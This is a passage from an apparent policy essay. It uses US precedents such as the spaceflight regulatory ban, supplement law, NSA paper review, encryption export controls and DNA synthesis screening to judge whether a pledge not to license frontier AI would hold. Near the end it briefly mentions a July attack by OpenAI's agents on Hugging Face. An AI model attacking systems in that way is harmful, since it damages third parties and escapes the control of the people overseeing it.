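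James Oberstar, a Democrat on the Transportation Committee, asked whether tickets would carry a notice that there was no safety until after you were dead. The bill containing the ban passed by only 269 votes to 110, whereas an earlier bill had passed by 402 to 1 in March (SpaceNews, 2004). Within weeks of its signing, Oberstar proposed letting the FAA set minimum standards immediately. In *Introducing a Bill to Enhance the Safety of Commercial Space Flight*, Oberstar (2005) said that the ban wrote a "Tombstone Mentality" into law, and that close regulation of aircraft since the 1920s had not prevented the development of the jet. Congress did not adopt his bill.

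The accident he had feared came on 31 October 2014, when SpaceShipTwo, which Scaled Composites was building for Virgin Galactic, broke up over California during a test flight. The co-pilot died and the pilot was badly hurt. Debris fell along five miles of desert but injured nobody on the ground. Federal accident investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board found in *In-Flight Breakup During Test Flight, Scaled Composites SpaceShipTwo* that the co-pilot had unlocked the movable tail too early, at 0.8 times the speed of sound instead of 1.4. The tail swung up and the craft tore apart. The board blamed Scaled Composites for not protecting against a single human error.

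It also criticised the FAA. According to Spaceflight Now's *SpaceShipTwo mishap due to pilot error and company training oversight* (2015), the agency had waived a hazard-analysis requirement although the company had not requested a waiver. Its managers had also blocked technical questions that did not directly concern public safety but might have exposed the problem. The ban may well have contributed to this by giving staff a reason to treat the crew's safety as outside their responsibility.

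The act allows a rule after this kind of crash, but the FAA made none, and the investigators did not recommend one, as the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025) points out. Congress had already extended the ban once before the crash, in the 2012 act that also protected model aircraft. In November 2015 it extended the ban again, to October 2023.

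As that date approached, Congress extended the ban for short periods. The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (2023) gave the expiry date as 1 January 2024. An update the next February gave 9 March, and by April the Congressional Research Service (2024) gave 11 May. An aviation act then extended the ban to 1 January 2025. According to SpaceNews, this disappointed many in the industry, who had hoped for a date closer to the October 2031 proposed by a House committee. In December 2024 the annual defence act moved the expiry to 1 January 2028, which was still the date when the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (2026) appeared on 17 November. If Congress lets the ban lapse then, it will have lasted 23 years instead of eight.

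The FAA told Congress in 2023 that it and the industry were ready for the ban to end. The RAND Corporation, in a study that Congress had required, also recommended letting it expire. RAND found no sign that the ban had helped companies agree on voluntary safety standards, one of the main things they were supposed to do while it lasted. But every operator on the FAA's advisory committee called the ban crucial, and the committee thought that flights might take decades to become routine enough for regulation. In April 2025, a second committee, made up of industry representatives and experts, saw no urgent need for new rules. Nobody has set a measurable test of readiness, so an industry that wants more time can always argue that it is still young.

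The private spaceflight industry is also still very small, with only 51 missions flown with people aboard by May 2025. One of the 36 suborbital launches (2.8 per cent) ended in a catastrophic failure, whereas American airlines had fewer than 0.15 accidents per 100,000 scheduled flights in 2023. The ban has survived the death of a professional test pilot, but no paying passenger has died, and the death of a tourist on live television would be a harder test.

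Even the current administration, which wants many more launches, has kept the licence that protects the public. RTTNews' *FAA Announces Major Move To Streamline Commercial Space Licensing* (2026) describes a July proposal to let the FAA waive environmental rules for launches while leaving public-safety requirements alone. *Cleared For Takeoff* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley, reports three further proposals in November and a larger overhaul planned for 2027. These changes would make the licence quicker to get without abolishing it.

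### Dietary supplements

The campaign for the supplements law had far more supporters than either of the others. Senator Orrin Hatch was a Republican from Utah, where many supplement makers are based. When he brought his bill to the floor on 13 August 1994, he claimed to speak for "100 million people" who wanted to be free of "one tiny agency", the FDA (Congressional Record (1994)). President Clinton, a Democrat, signed the bill on 25 October and sounded nearly as enthusiastic. In *Statement on Signing the Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994*, Clinton (1994) praised an alliance of manufacturers, nutrition experts and consumers, and credited an "unofficial army" of health-conscious people with changing the law.

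The closest the act comes to the blunt wording of section 336 is a finding in the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 103-417* (1994) that the government "should not take any actions to impose unreasonable regulatory barriers" to the flow of safe products. The finding explains why Congress acted but isn't binding by itself. The act instead protects supplements through its rules about proof, which reverse those for drugs. A supplement is unlawful on safety grounds if it presents "a significant or unreasonable risk of illness or injury" when people use it as directed (quoted in FindLaw's *Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act Summary*), and the government has to prove the risk. WholeFoods Magazine's *Industry Trailblazers and the Fight for Health Freedom*, from the trade press, still celebrates this shift in the burden of proof.

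Ingredients on the market before 15 October 1994 need no safety review. A company using a newer ingredient generally has to send the FDA its safety evidence 75 days before selling the product, and may go ahead if the agency does not respond. In the terms used for AI models, this is notification. The health secretary also has a power to halt, and can take a supplement off the market at once if it poses an imminent hazard.

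Ephedra, a herb that people took to lose weight or gain energy, severely tested this arrangement. It contains stimulants that raise heart rate and blood pressure. The FDA proposed limits on it in 1997 but withdrew most of them in 2000 after criticism of its evidence. In February 2003 Steve Bechler, a 23-year-old pitcher for the Baltimore Orioles, collapsed at training and died of heatstroke. He had been taking an ephedra product, and the medical examiner thought it had contributed to his death. By the end of that year officials had linked about 155 deaths to the herb, though such reports don't prove that ephedra caused the deaths. The FDA banned ephedra supplements in 2004. A manufacturer sued, but an appeals court upheld the ban in 2006.

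The 1994 act let a dangerous product stay on sale for a decade while the government gathered proof, and critics could fault it for that. But the agency did remove the product without any change to the act. The act's defenders could point to this, which made it easier for Congress to leave the exemption alone.

Congress instead fixed a narrower problem. Metabolife, a large seller of ephedra, had received thousands of complaints from customers and not passed them to the FDA, because no law required it to. An act of December 2006 requires supplement companies to report deaths, hospital stays and other serious harm within 15 business days of hearing about them. Hatch helped to sponsor the act, and the main trade associations supported it. They had also won the exemption that the new duty helped to preserve. Most supplements still go on sale without anyone's approval, 32 years after the 1994 act.

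### Why one ban fell and two lasted

The cases differ in at least five ways that could explain their different fates.

| | Model aircraft | Private spaceflight | Supplements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is exposed to the unregulated risk | People in other aircraft and on the ground | Crew and passengers who accepted it | People who take the product |
| Number of users | From club members to about 820,000 registered owners in 2017 | 51 missions by May 2025 | Some 100 million in 1994, by Hatch's count |
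| Organised support | The hobbyists' club, with commercial operators on the other side | Every operator on the FAA's committee | Manufacturers and many customers |
| Expiry date | None | Yes, and Congress keeps moving it | None |
| Lesser duty beside the ban | None that the FAA could impose on hobbyists by rule | Written warnings and consent | Reports of serious harm, since 2006 |

Three cases can't show which of these differences mattered. With only one failure, anything peculiar to model aircraft will look like the cause. Suppose that none of the five factors had any effect, and that a coin toss decided whether each was present in each case. The chance that a given factor would still separate the failed ban from the two survivors in the expected direction is one in eight. The chance that at least one of the five would do so is

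1 − (7/8)^5,

or about 49 per cent.

The cases are also a poor basis for estimating a survival rate. The three laws have been in force for a combined total of about 61 years and one has been repealed, a hazard rate of roughly 1.6 per cent a year. With so small a sample, a standard 95 per cent interval runs from almost zero to about 9 per cent. The true uncertainty is larger, because the spaceflight and supplements laws are well known partly for having lasted so long. The cases do show how each factor works, which helps somewhat in judging whether it would work the same way for AI.

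Of the five factors, harm to bystanders has the best explanation. An airline passenger gets nothing from a stranger's drone and never agreed to the risk, whereas someone who buys a ticket to space or a bottle of pills has chosen it, and politicians can defend the lack of rules as respect for that choice. The spaceflight act treats the two groups differently within a single industry. Congress has repeatedly renewed the ban on rules to protect people aboard, while the licence that protects everyone else has stayed in place. The harms from frontier AI mostly fall on bystanders. A hospital whose network goes down in an AI-assisted attack may never have used the model. Some harms do fall on willing users, for instance when a chatbot gives bad medical advice, but the hacking abilities that prompted the June order threaten other people. This factor therefore suggests that any promise not to license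 frontier AI would be short-lived.

The effect of growth in the number of users is less clear. It weakened the model aircraft ban because the new owners were not part of the bargain between Congress and the clubs. But supplements had far more users from the start, and those users were the law's best defence because millions of them feared losing something they took every day. AI models also have very many users, but a licence would usually delay the next model and leave the current one available, so they would have less reason to write to Congress than people who thought the FDA would take away their vitamins. Growth is therefore probably weak evidence against a promise on AI licensing lasting.

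Both surviving bans had a united industry behind them. The Academy was well organised and had won its exemption in 2012, but it represented only one kind of flyer, and by 2018 commercial operators saw the exemption as an obstacle to their business. AI companies have more money and better access to the White House than any of these groups had, but they are less united. Some of their leaders helped to stop the first signing in May, and others have asked for stricter rules. On this factor, AI companies fall somewhere between the supplement makers of 1994 and the drone owners of 2018.

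Expiry dates have not weakened the spaceflight ban, even though its opponents only have to block a new vote, while its supporters have to win one. Supporters have usually attached the extension to a large bill that Congress had to pass anyway, and lawmakers who doubted the ban could vote for three more years without endorsing it permanently. The two laws without an expiry date had opposite fates, so we can infer little about how long Section 3(c) of the June order will last from its lack of one. Congress can also use unrelated bills to undo a ban. A defence act extended the spaceflight ban in 2024, but another undid Taylor's victory in 2017. Repeal is hard when it has to pass as its own bill, as Ragusa found, but much easier as a paragraph in a bill that lawmakers are unwilling to vote down.

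Of these factors, drafters have the most control over whether a ban leaves room for a lesser duty. After ephedra, Congress could require reports of harm and keep the exemption from approval, because the 1994 act did not rule out such a duty. Section 336 ruled out "any rule or regulation", so the FAA could not even keep a list of names, and Congress had to override the ban when it decided it wanted one. Frontier AI looks more like supplements here, because the June disclaimer leaves room for registration, incident reports and audits. After an accident, Congress could adopt one of these to answer the demand for action and still keep the promise. A reporting duty might not be enough if bystanders were harmed, since the supplements case only shows it working where users had accepted the risk. If AI companies obtained a ban as broad as section 336, Congress would have to override it even to create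 a simple register of models.

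## Voluntary review in cryptography and biotechnology

The June order invites AI companies to take part in a voluntary review. In 1981 a panel proposed a similar arrangement for cryptography, in which academics would voluntarily show the NSA their papers before publishing them. George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee, warned that a voluntary system could be a first step towards a compulsory one.

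He turned out to be wrong about his own field. Developers of genetically modified foods also still consult the government voluntarily. But screening of synthetic DNA orders, which companies began voluntarily, is becoming compulsory for anyone who buys DNA with federal research money.

### The NSA and academic papers

Davida had personal reasons for his distrust. In October 1977 his university applied for a patent on an encryption device he had invented. Six months later the Patent Office ordered him to keep the invention secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. It gave no reason or end date, and withdrew the order in June 1978 after public protests. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes several such disputes. In one, an NSA employee wrote from his home address to a society of electrical engineers, warning that speakers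 at its 1977 symposium might be breaking the law on arms exports. The engineers held the symposium anyway, and the government took no action. Admiral Bobby Inman, then the NSA's director, denied any attempt to suppress research and pointed to a Senate committee's finding that the employee had acted on his own.

The agency did have a motive, because its code machines stayed in service for decades and published research could teach foreign governments to attack American codes or improve their own. In 1980 Inman told the National Science Foundation that grant proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of the RSA encryption method, would probably lead to results that were dangerous to publish. The foundation funded both men, but Adleman's grant required him to report anything that might need classification and to delay publication for up to 60 days if officials wanted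 to review it. Rivest's university, MIT, already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts. It objected to the same wording and negotiated different terms.

In the same year the American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's general counsel. They first considered a compulsory system in which the NSA would review every paper on cryptography before publication. They rejected it, partly because they lacked security clearances and so could not judge how much secrecy the country needed. They also thought researchers would cooperate more readily with a voluntary system.

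*Report of the Public Cryptography Study Group* (Denning, 1981), published in a computing journal, sets out the study group's alternative, a voluntary review process. An author would send a manuscript to the NSA and to a journal at the same time. The agency would promptly return it with any requests for changes, cuts or delay, and with its reasons as far as it could give them. An author who disagreed could go to a committee of five, two chosen by the agency's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors and journals could ignore the process, including the committee's advice. Davida was the only member of the study group who voted against the proposal.

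By 1982 the agency had handled about 46 papers and objected to two, and it settled both cases with the authors. According to Wallerstein, it still feared that a "blockbuster" paper reporting a radical breakthrough might slip through, and that this would become more likely as private companies hired more cryptographers. Compulsory review would have been the obvious remedy, but Congress never created it. The voluntary scheme faded as the field grew, and cryptographers now post their papers online without asking anyone.

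This is fairly weak evidence that voluntary reviews generally stay voluntary. Wallerstein points out that the field had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA understood the papers because it used cryptography itself, and few of them worried it. The agency also had other ways to apply pressure. It could influence grants, the Patent Office could issue secrecy orders, and the State Department could refuse export licences.

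### Reagan's promise on fundamental research

Wallerstein's history appeared in a larger study of whether open science was helping the Soviet Union. The study's panel, chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, found that the Soviets had obtained a good deal of American technology, but that universities and open scientific communication had contributed little. President Reagan accepted this finding in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189) of 21 September 1985. The directive makes it government policy that "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted" (White House, 1985). If national security requires control over federally funded university research, the government must classify it rather than create a vaguer category of sensitive but unclassified science.

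The directive has formally remained in force for 41 years. In November 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks, the national security adviser wrote in a letter that it "shall remain in effect" while the administration reviewed its export controls (Rice (2001), in *Condoleezza Rice Letter on NSDD 189*). The Congressional Research Service (2006) still described it as current policy, and the Defense Department reaffirmed it in May 2010 (Aftergood (2010), in *DoD Affirms Policy on Open Research*). Stanford's *Fundamental Research* (2021), a guide for the university's researchers last updated in May 2025, still takes its definition of fundamental research from the directive. This record is good but not extraordinary, since about 63 per cent of executive orders would last as long at their average revocation rate of 1.1 per cent a year.

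NSDD-189 has survived less consistently in practice than it has formally. The directive allows restrictions imposed by statute, so it leaves export law in place, much as section 5(a) of the June order does. Congress used that exception in the late 1990s to move all satellites from the Commerce Department's control to the stricter system for weapons. COGR, an association of research universities, noted that the change covered research satellites and the data about them, although nobody had revoked NSDD-189. In July 2026 the White House issued a policy against dangerous experiments that alter biological agents, and the policy restricts some research without classifying it.

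The directive gives AI companies little protection because it distinguishes fundamental research, whose results scientists share broadly, from proprietary research and product development. It protects a professor who publishes a new training method, but not a company that keeps its methods and weights secret.

### Encryption exports and the Clipper chip

Americans could always sell and use strong encryption at home without a licence. The government controlled it indirectly, because American law treated encryption as a munition and required a licence to export it. In the early 1990s officials readily approved the export of mass-market programs only if they used short keys, typically of 40 bits. A key of n bits has

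2^n

possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of someone who tries them all. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, which in 1995 a French student needed eight days to search with spare computers. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38, far beyond any computer.

Under US export rules, a software company that wanted customers abroad could sell strong encryption to Americans and a weak version to everyone else, or save money by selling the weak version to both. When a company sold only the weak version, the export rules made Americans less secure. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (National Academies, 1996) describes how officials also used the controls on technical data to restrict papers at open meetings inside the United States, reasoning that a foreigner in the audience might carry the information home. Americans likewise lost access to models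 because of the June 2026 letter to Anthropic, although the letter denied them only to foreigners.

The government also tried a voluntary scheme. On 16 April 1993 the White House announced "a voluntary program to improve security and privacy of telephone communications" that would also help the police (quoted in ACM 1994). The program centred on the Clipper chip, which scrambled phone calls with a strong cipher. Two federal agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and investigators with legal authority to listen could obtain both halves. Officials hoped the government's own purchases would make the chip a standard.

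Hardly anyone outside the US government wanted the Clipper chip. Foreign buyers, such as a French bank, had no reason to buy a telephone whose encryption keys the US government held, and many Americans didn't want the government to hold the keys to their own calls. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way to use the chip's encryption while bypassing the feature that gave police access. By 1996 the chip had failed commercially.

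Some officials then asked for compulsion, as Davida had feared. Louis Freeh, the director of the FBI, wanted a law that would guarantee the police access to encrypted messages. In September 1997 the House Intelligence Committee approved a bill that would have banned the sale of new encryption products that lacked such access, even inside the United States. The House Commerce Committee rejected a similar amendment two weeks later, and the full House never voted on either.

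The export licence was also challenged in court. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish it. He sued in 1995 and won before a district judge. In May 1999, in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled two to one that the licensing system, as it applied to source code, was an unlawful prior restraint on speech. But in September 1999 the court withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, and the government changed its rules before the rehearing.

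The United States relaxed its export controls on encryption over a little more than three years. In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department. The new rules allowed companies to export encryption with 56-bit keys, but only if they promised to develop products that let the police recover a key. The government dropped that condition at the end of 1998. From January 2000 a company could export ordinary retail encryption of any strength after a single technical review, and a programmer could put source code on the internet without a licence if he sent the government its address.

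Four pressures led the government to relax its export controls on encryption. The controls looked pointless because encryption was already available abroad. In June 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made outside the United States, in 35 countries. Companies needed strong encryption to sell goods and banking services online, and most members of the House had cosponsored a bill to free its export. The *Bernstein* panel had ruled against the licence, and its opinion still stood when the White House announced the final relaxation on 16 September 1999. Officials also couldn't keep code inside the country. Supporters of PGP, a free encryption program, printed its source code as a book, which the export rules didn't cover, then mailed the book abroad and scanned it back into computers.

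The pressures all grew at once, so the history doesn't show which mattered most. I think the court deserves less credit than it usually gets, because the government had been loosening the rules since 1996.

### From Asilomar to the Coordinated Framework

Biologists asked for limits on their own work before any government did. In 1974 a group of leading scientists called for a pause on some experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar, California, and agreed to resume most of this work under safety measures matched to the risk. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the idea into guidelines in 1976. The guidelines call for each research institution to set up a biosafety committee to oversee the work (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*).

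A university that breaks the NIH guidelines can lose its NIH funding. A company that takes no such funding can ignore them, though most companies chose to follow them. In 1977 members of Congress introduced several bills to extend the rules to everyone, but none passed. Scientists lobbied against the bills, and as the experiments went on without the feared accidents, the NIH loosened its guidelines. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, did make them compulsory for all laboratories within its limits, including private ones, so the voluntary national system didn't prevent local regulation of companies.

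By the mid-1980s, companies wanted to plant modified crops and sell modified products. In June 1986 the Reagan administration issued the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which concluded that existing laws were mostly adequate. It proposed no new licensing law and divided oversight among the agencies that already regulated food, plants and pesticides.

But some of those existing laws required licences. From 1987 the Department of Agriculture used a law against plant pests to require permits for field trials of many modified plants. A seed company that had read the framework as a promise of no permits would have been surprised. Few people called this a broken promise, because the framework had stated that the old laws would apply. The June disclaimer also leaves older laws in force, but Sacks had presented it as a ban.

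### Genetically modified foods

The FDA relied on cooperation more than the Department of Agriculture did. Under its policy of May 1992, it treats most foods from modified plants like other foods, which need no approval before sale, but it invites developers to consult it first. A developer describes the new plant and summarises its safety data, and the FDA's scientists ask questions. If the answers satisfy them, the agency writes that it has no further questions. The letter isn't an approval, and the developer remains legally responsible for the food's safety.

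On 18 January 2001, two days before President Clinton left office, the FDA proposed to make this consultation compulsory. Developers would have had to notify the agency at least 120 days before selling a new modified food. The agency never finalized the rule, and after 34 years the consultation is still voluntary. It covers well over 150 plant varieties, and the FDA has said that developers consult it on essentially everything they bring to market.

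The 2001 rule looked unnecessary because it would mostly have required what nearly all companies already did. Companies had good reasons to consult the FDA. The agency can seize unsafe food, and older law requires approval for a modified plant that contains a new additive, so a developer who skips the consultation relies on its own lawyers having read the statute correctly. Grain traders and food manufacturers also don't want a crop without the FDA's letter, so a developer who refused could be left with seed that nobody will buy. Refusing would save only a few months at the end of a project that has often taken a decade.

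Visible harm has been rare. In 2000, traces of StarLink, a maize that regulators had approved only for animal feed, turned up in taco shells, and companies recalled hundreds of products. Some people reported allergic reactions, but federal investigators couldn't confirm that the maize had caused them. If the maize had killed someone, the 2001 proposal might well have become law.

Critics can fairly call this arrangement voluntary in name only, because a developer waits for a letter before it sells, which is close to the earlier definition of de facto licensing. Unlike the AI reviews of summer 2026, the FDA publishes what it expects to see and lists the consultations it has completed, so a company can prepare for the questions and check how rivals fared. These differences help explain why the FDA's consultation has lasted so long. The criticism that the system is too weak also has some merit,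 because the agency relies largely on data that the developer chose to collect.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories can order DNA online by entering the sequence they need, which a company then makes and mails to them. Somebody could use such a service to order parts of a deadly virus. To screen orders, a company compares each sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and checks who the customer is. In 2002, scientists in New York showed why screening might matter by building a working poliovirus from its published sequence and mail-order DNA.

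DNA synthesis companies started the screening of orders. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Blue Heron Biotech agreed to test software that compared orders with a database of dangerous agents. In June 2006 *The Guardian* used an invented company name to order a 78-letter fragment of smallpox DNA, which was delivered to a house in London. Seven companies formed a consortium that summer, partly to prevent misuse and partly, as Epstein and colleagues explain, to lobby for sensible regulation before anything bad happened.

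In December 2006 a federal advisory board recommended compulsory common standards, with federal research money tied to suppliers that met them. Officials instead chose voluntary guidance, which they could update quickly as the science changed and which needed no regulator. The Federal Register's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010) states, "Following this Guidance is voluntary". An earlier draft had recommended screening only orders of 200 base pairs or more. The final text covered every order of double-stranded DNA, after commenters pointed out that most suppliers already screened them all.

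Participation was high from the start, as it was for modified foods, but price competition worked against it. In 2009 two of the largest manufacturers proposed a cheaper, fully automatic check without human experts, then withdrew it within months after critics called it less effective. Ten years later Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher, told KPBS (2019) that the cost of making genes kept falling while screening costs were "kind of fixed", because a highly paid employee has to look into every near match. If screening added $5 to the average order, to use invented figures, its share of the price would rise from 5 to 25 per cent as that price fell from $100 to $20, and a rival that didn't screen could undercut by that amount. Gronvall wanted all federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that followed the guidelines, which would make screening a competitive advantage.

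The Biden administration adopted that idea in OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), issued under the same executive order that required reports on large AI training runs. By then, the major suppliers commonly screened their orders but smaller ones did so inconsistently, according to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026). The framework's first stage was due to begin on 26 April 2025. Nine days later, Trump ordered his officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, with stronger enforcement, but they took 18 months.

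The replacement came on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that anyone with federal life-sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more letters with software that a federal standards institute has verified, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. If a researcher breaks the policy, the whole institution can lose its funding, with a ban of up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

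The policy doesn't cover privately funded buyers. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that 25 per cent of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. A future administration can also revise the policy, as Trump's administration did with Biden's version. A bill from Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, would extend screening to privately funded buyers by requiring it of every supplier that sells to American customers, with audits and test attacks (AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*). Congress hasn't passed the bill.

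A little arithmetic shows why advocates aren't content with high voluntary participation. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, a post from a biosecurity funder, set a goal for 2030 that more than 80 per cent of suppliers screen. If exactly 80 per cent do, and a criminal tries five suppliers at random, the chance that at least one of them doesn't screen is

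1 − 0.8^5,

or about 67 per cent. If the screeners also miss one dangerous order in ten, his chance of success rises to about 81 per cent. These figures flatter him somewhat, since he has a 72 per cent chance of being caught by the first supplier he tries, and that supplier may call the FBI. But a supplier that refuses to take part can undo much of what the others achieve, whereas a seed company that skipped the FDA's consultation would endanger only its own customers.

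DNA screening is the case that best fits Davida's warning, though not very well. He expected officials to extend their own power, but the government was slow and many of those it would regulate pushed it to act. Major synthesis companies have endorsed a law for the whole market, and in June 2026 researchers, former officials and the heads of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking Congress for one (ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*). No attack with synthetic DNA had prompted this push, but the fear that AI would help people design pathogens added some of the pressure that an accident might otherwise have created.

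### Would a voluntary review of AI models stay voluntary?

The two long-running biotechnology reviews suggest that a government can leave a review voluntary when almost everyone takes part, nobody can point to a serious harm, and buyers insist on the review. The last row of the table gives a rough judgement for frontier models.

| Review | Participation | Visible harm | Demand from buyers | Position in December 2026 |
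|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA consultation on modified foods | Nearly universal | None confirmed | Strong | Voluntary since 1992 |
| DNA screening | High among large suppliers, uneven among small ones | No known attack | Weak before federal funders required it | Becoming compulsory for federally funded buyers |
| Review of frontier models | High among leading American developers, as far as outsiders can tell | Yes | Weak | Voluntary on paper |

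Participation is the most favourable of the three for AI. Only a few American companies build frontier models, about as few as there were cryptographers in 1981, and the NSA again has the expertise to judge what they submit. But Wallerstein's other condition is missing. The NSA objected to two of 46 papers, while a fixed threshold for hacking ability would eventually catch every new frontier model. A review that rarely leads to objections is a small burden on participants, but one that delays each important product gives them a reason to leave or to demand that their rivals face the same delay. The DNA companies made a similar demand once screening became a large share of their costs.

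Developers outside the scheme are a harder problem. If a Chinese company publishes the weights of a model that hacks as well as the reviewed ones, the review protects much less. The American government gave up its controls on encryption because of foreign encryption, whereas many people now think DNA controls should cover everyone because some suppliers don't screen. The difference is probably that code crosses a border in seconds, while DNA has to be shipped, and a government can regulate whoever ships it. Frontier models resemble both. Officials can find the chips and data centres needed to train one, so control before release is practical in a way that it never was for encryption software. But after a company publishes the weights, they are as hard to recall as PGP was.

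AI's harms are more visible than those of all these technologies. Strong encryption has victims, but its harm mostly appears as wiretaps that produce nothing, and the police can't easily show the public a crime they failed to overhear. A break-in by an AI system leaves a named victim. ChinaTalk attributes a growing recognition in Washington that the dangers may be real to the export ban on Fable and the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

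Buyers such as hospitals could insist on reviewed AI models, as grain traders did with modified crops, but they can't currently find out which models have passed because the threshold is classified and the framework is unpublished. The government could issue a public letter after each review, as the FDA does. It could also buy only reviewed models for its own use, which is how the DNA policy works. Neither step would conflict with the disclaimer. But if federal contracts became large enough, few companies would refuse review, and it would be about as voluntary as the FDA's.

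## Accidents and attacks as causes of reversal

The argument that a licence for AI will come anyway relies partly on accidents to create demand for control. Mark and Scher begin their legal study with the similar idea that governments have historically adapted to new technology after a catastrophe. Their three examples are the FAA, which Congress created after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956; the accelerated vaccine programme, which the government began once Covid-19 was already a pandemic; and the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the financial crisis.

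None of these responses introduced licensing for a new kind of product. American airliners had needed federal certificates since the 1920s, the vaccine programme got products to market faster, and Dodd-Frank mostly added rules for firms that regulators already supervised. The examples support the widely accepted claim that disasters lead governments to act, but they can't be used to estimate how often governments act by requiring approval in advance.

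### Why some accidents change the law

In the 1980s the political scientist John Kingdon explained new policies as the result of three "streams" meeting. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes them as the recognition of a problem, the development of workable proposals, and the political climate, including elections and lobbying. Experts may refine a proposal for years while nobody in power cares about the problem, or voters may be angry about a problem that nobody knows how to fix. A new law becomes likely when all three streams meet, but they usually don't stay together for long.

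An accident can bring them together. Kingdon called such an accident a focusing event, and Thomas Birkland later narrowed the term to sudden, fairly rare and harmful events that officials and the public learn about at the same time. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), Birkland found that most of the natural disasters and industrial accidents he studied changed which issues dominated debate in their field. Interest groups often then tried to widen or contain the issue. But these events work differently at different times and in different fields, according to the encyclopedia entry *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*.

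*Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (Carpenter and Sin, 2007) describes a simpler account that many scholars share. In this "tragedy narrative", a dramatic event turns the public against an unregulated market, and politicians respond with rules. That account doesn't explain why the rules take one form rather than another. Kingdon's theory suggests this is because politicians in a hurry adopt a proposal that somebody has already drafted. For example, Congress had been arguing about liability for oil spills for some fourteen years when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990.

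If this is right, a serious AI accident would help whichever proposal already had a draft text and sponsors, and that proposal might not involve licensing.

### Medicines

Congress has gone straight to licensing after an accident at least once. In 1901 a batch of diphtheria antitoxin contaminated with tetanus killed thirteen children, and the next year Congress required licences for such biological products, according to *Part V*, a chapter of the FDA's official history. Congress took sixty years to do the same for ordinary drugs.

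Under the Food and Drugs Act of 1906, officials could act against adulterated or mislabelled drugs only after they had gone on sale. Smith, head of the FDA's new-drug branch, recalls in the 1956 article *Assuring the Safety of New Drugs* that a company could sell a new drug without consulting any federal agency. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a popular treatment for infections. Its chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell, but not its toxicity, and sent out 633 shipments.

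Elixir Sulfanilamide killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. Selling it was not illegal on safety grounds, and officials could seize it only because the word "elixir" falsely implied that it contained alcohol. If the label had said "solution", they would have had no case. Nearly all of the FDA's 239 field inspectors and chemists helped track down the bottles, and they recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) gives a detailed account.

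By then, a bill to replace the 1906 law had spent five years in Congress, according to the FDA's *Part II*. President Roosevelt signed it on 25 June 1938, about eight months after the first reports of deaths. The theory of focusing events explains the law's timing well but its content less well. Early drafts would only have treated a drug as mislabelled if it was unsafe for its advertised use. After the deaths, Congress added a section that required companies to send the FDA evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

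This was the 60-day rule mentioned earlier. It was not yet a full licence because, according to the FDA, an application took effect unless officials intervened. Officials still stopped many drugs. By January 1956 companies had filed 10,350 applications, of which 7,365 had taken effect. Smith reports that about 1,800 of the rest were incomplete and that companies had withdrawn some 500, usually after the FDA objected to the evidence of safety.

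In 1960 the drug company Merrell applied to sell thalidomide in the United States as a sedative. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, its newest reviewer. It was only the second she had handled, and her supervisors expected an easy case, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026). She repeatedly found the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day review period each time. Meanwhile, doctors abroad discovered that thalidomide caused severe birth defects. The drug harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide. It never went on general sale in the United States, but American doctors had given it to about 20,000 patients in loosely run trials.

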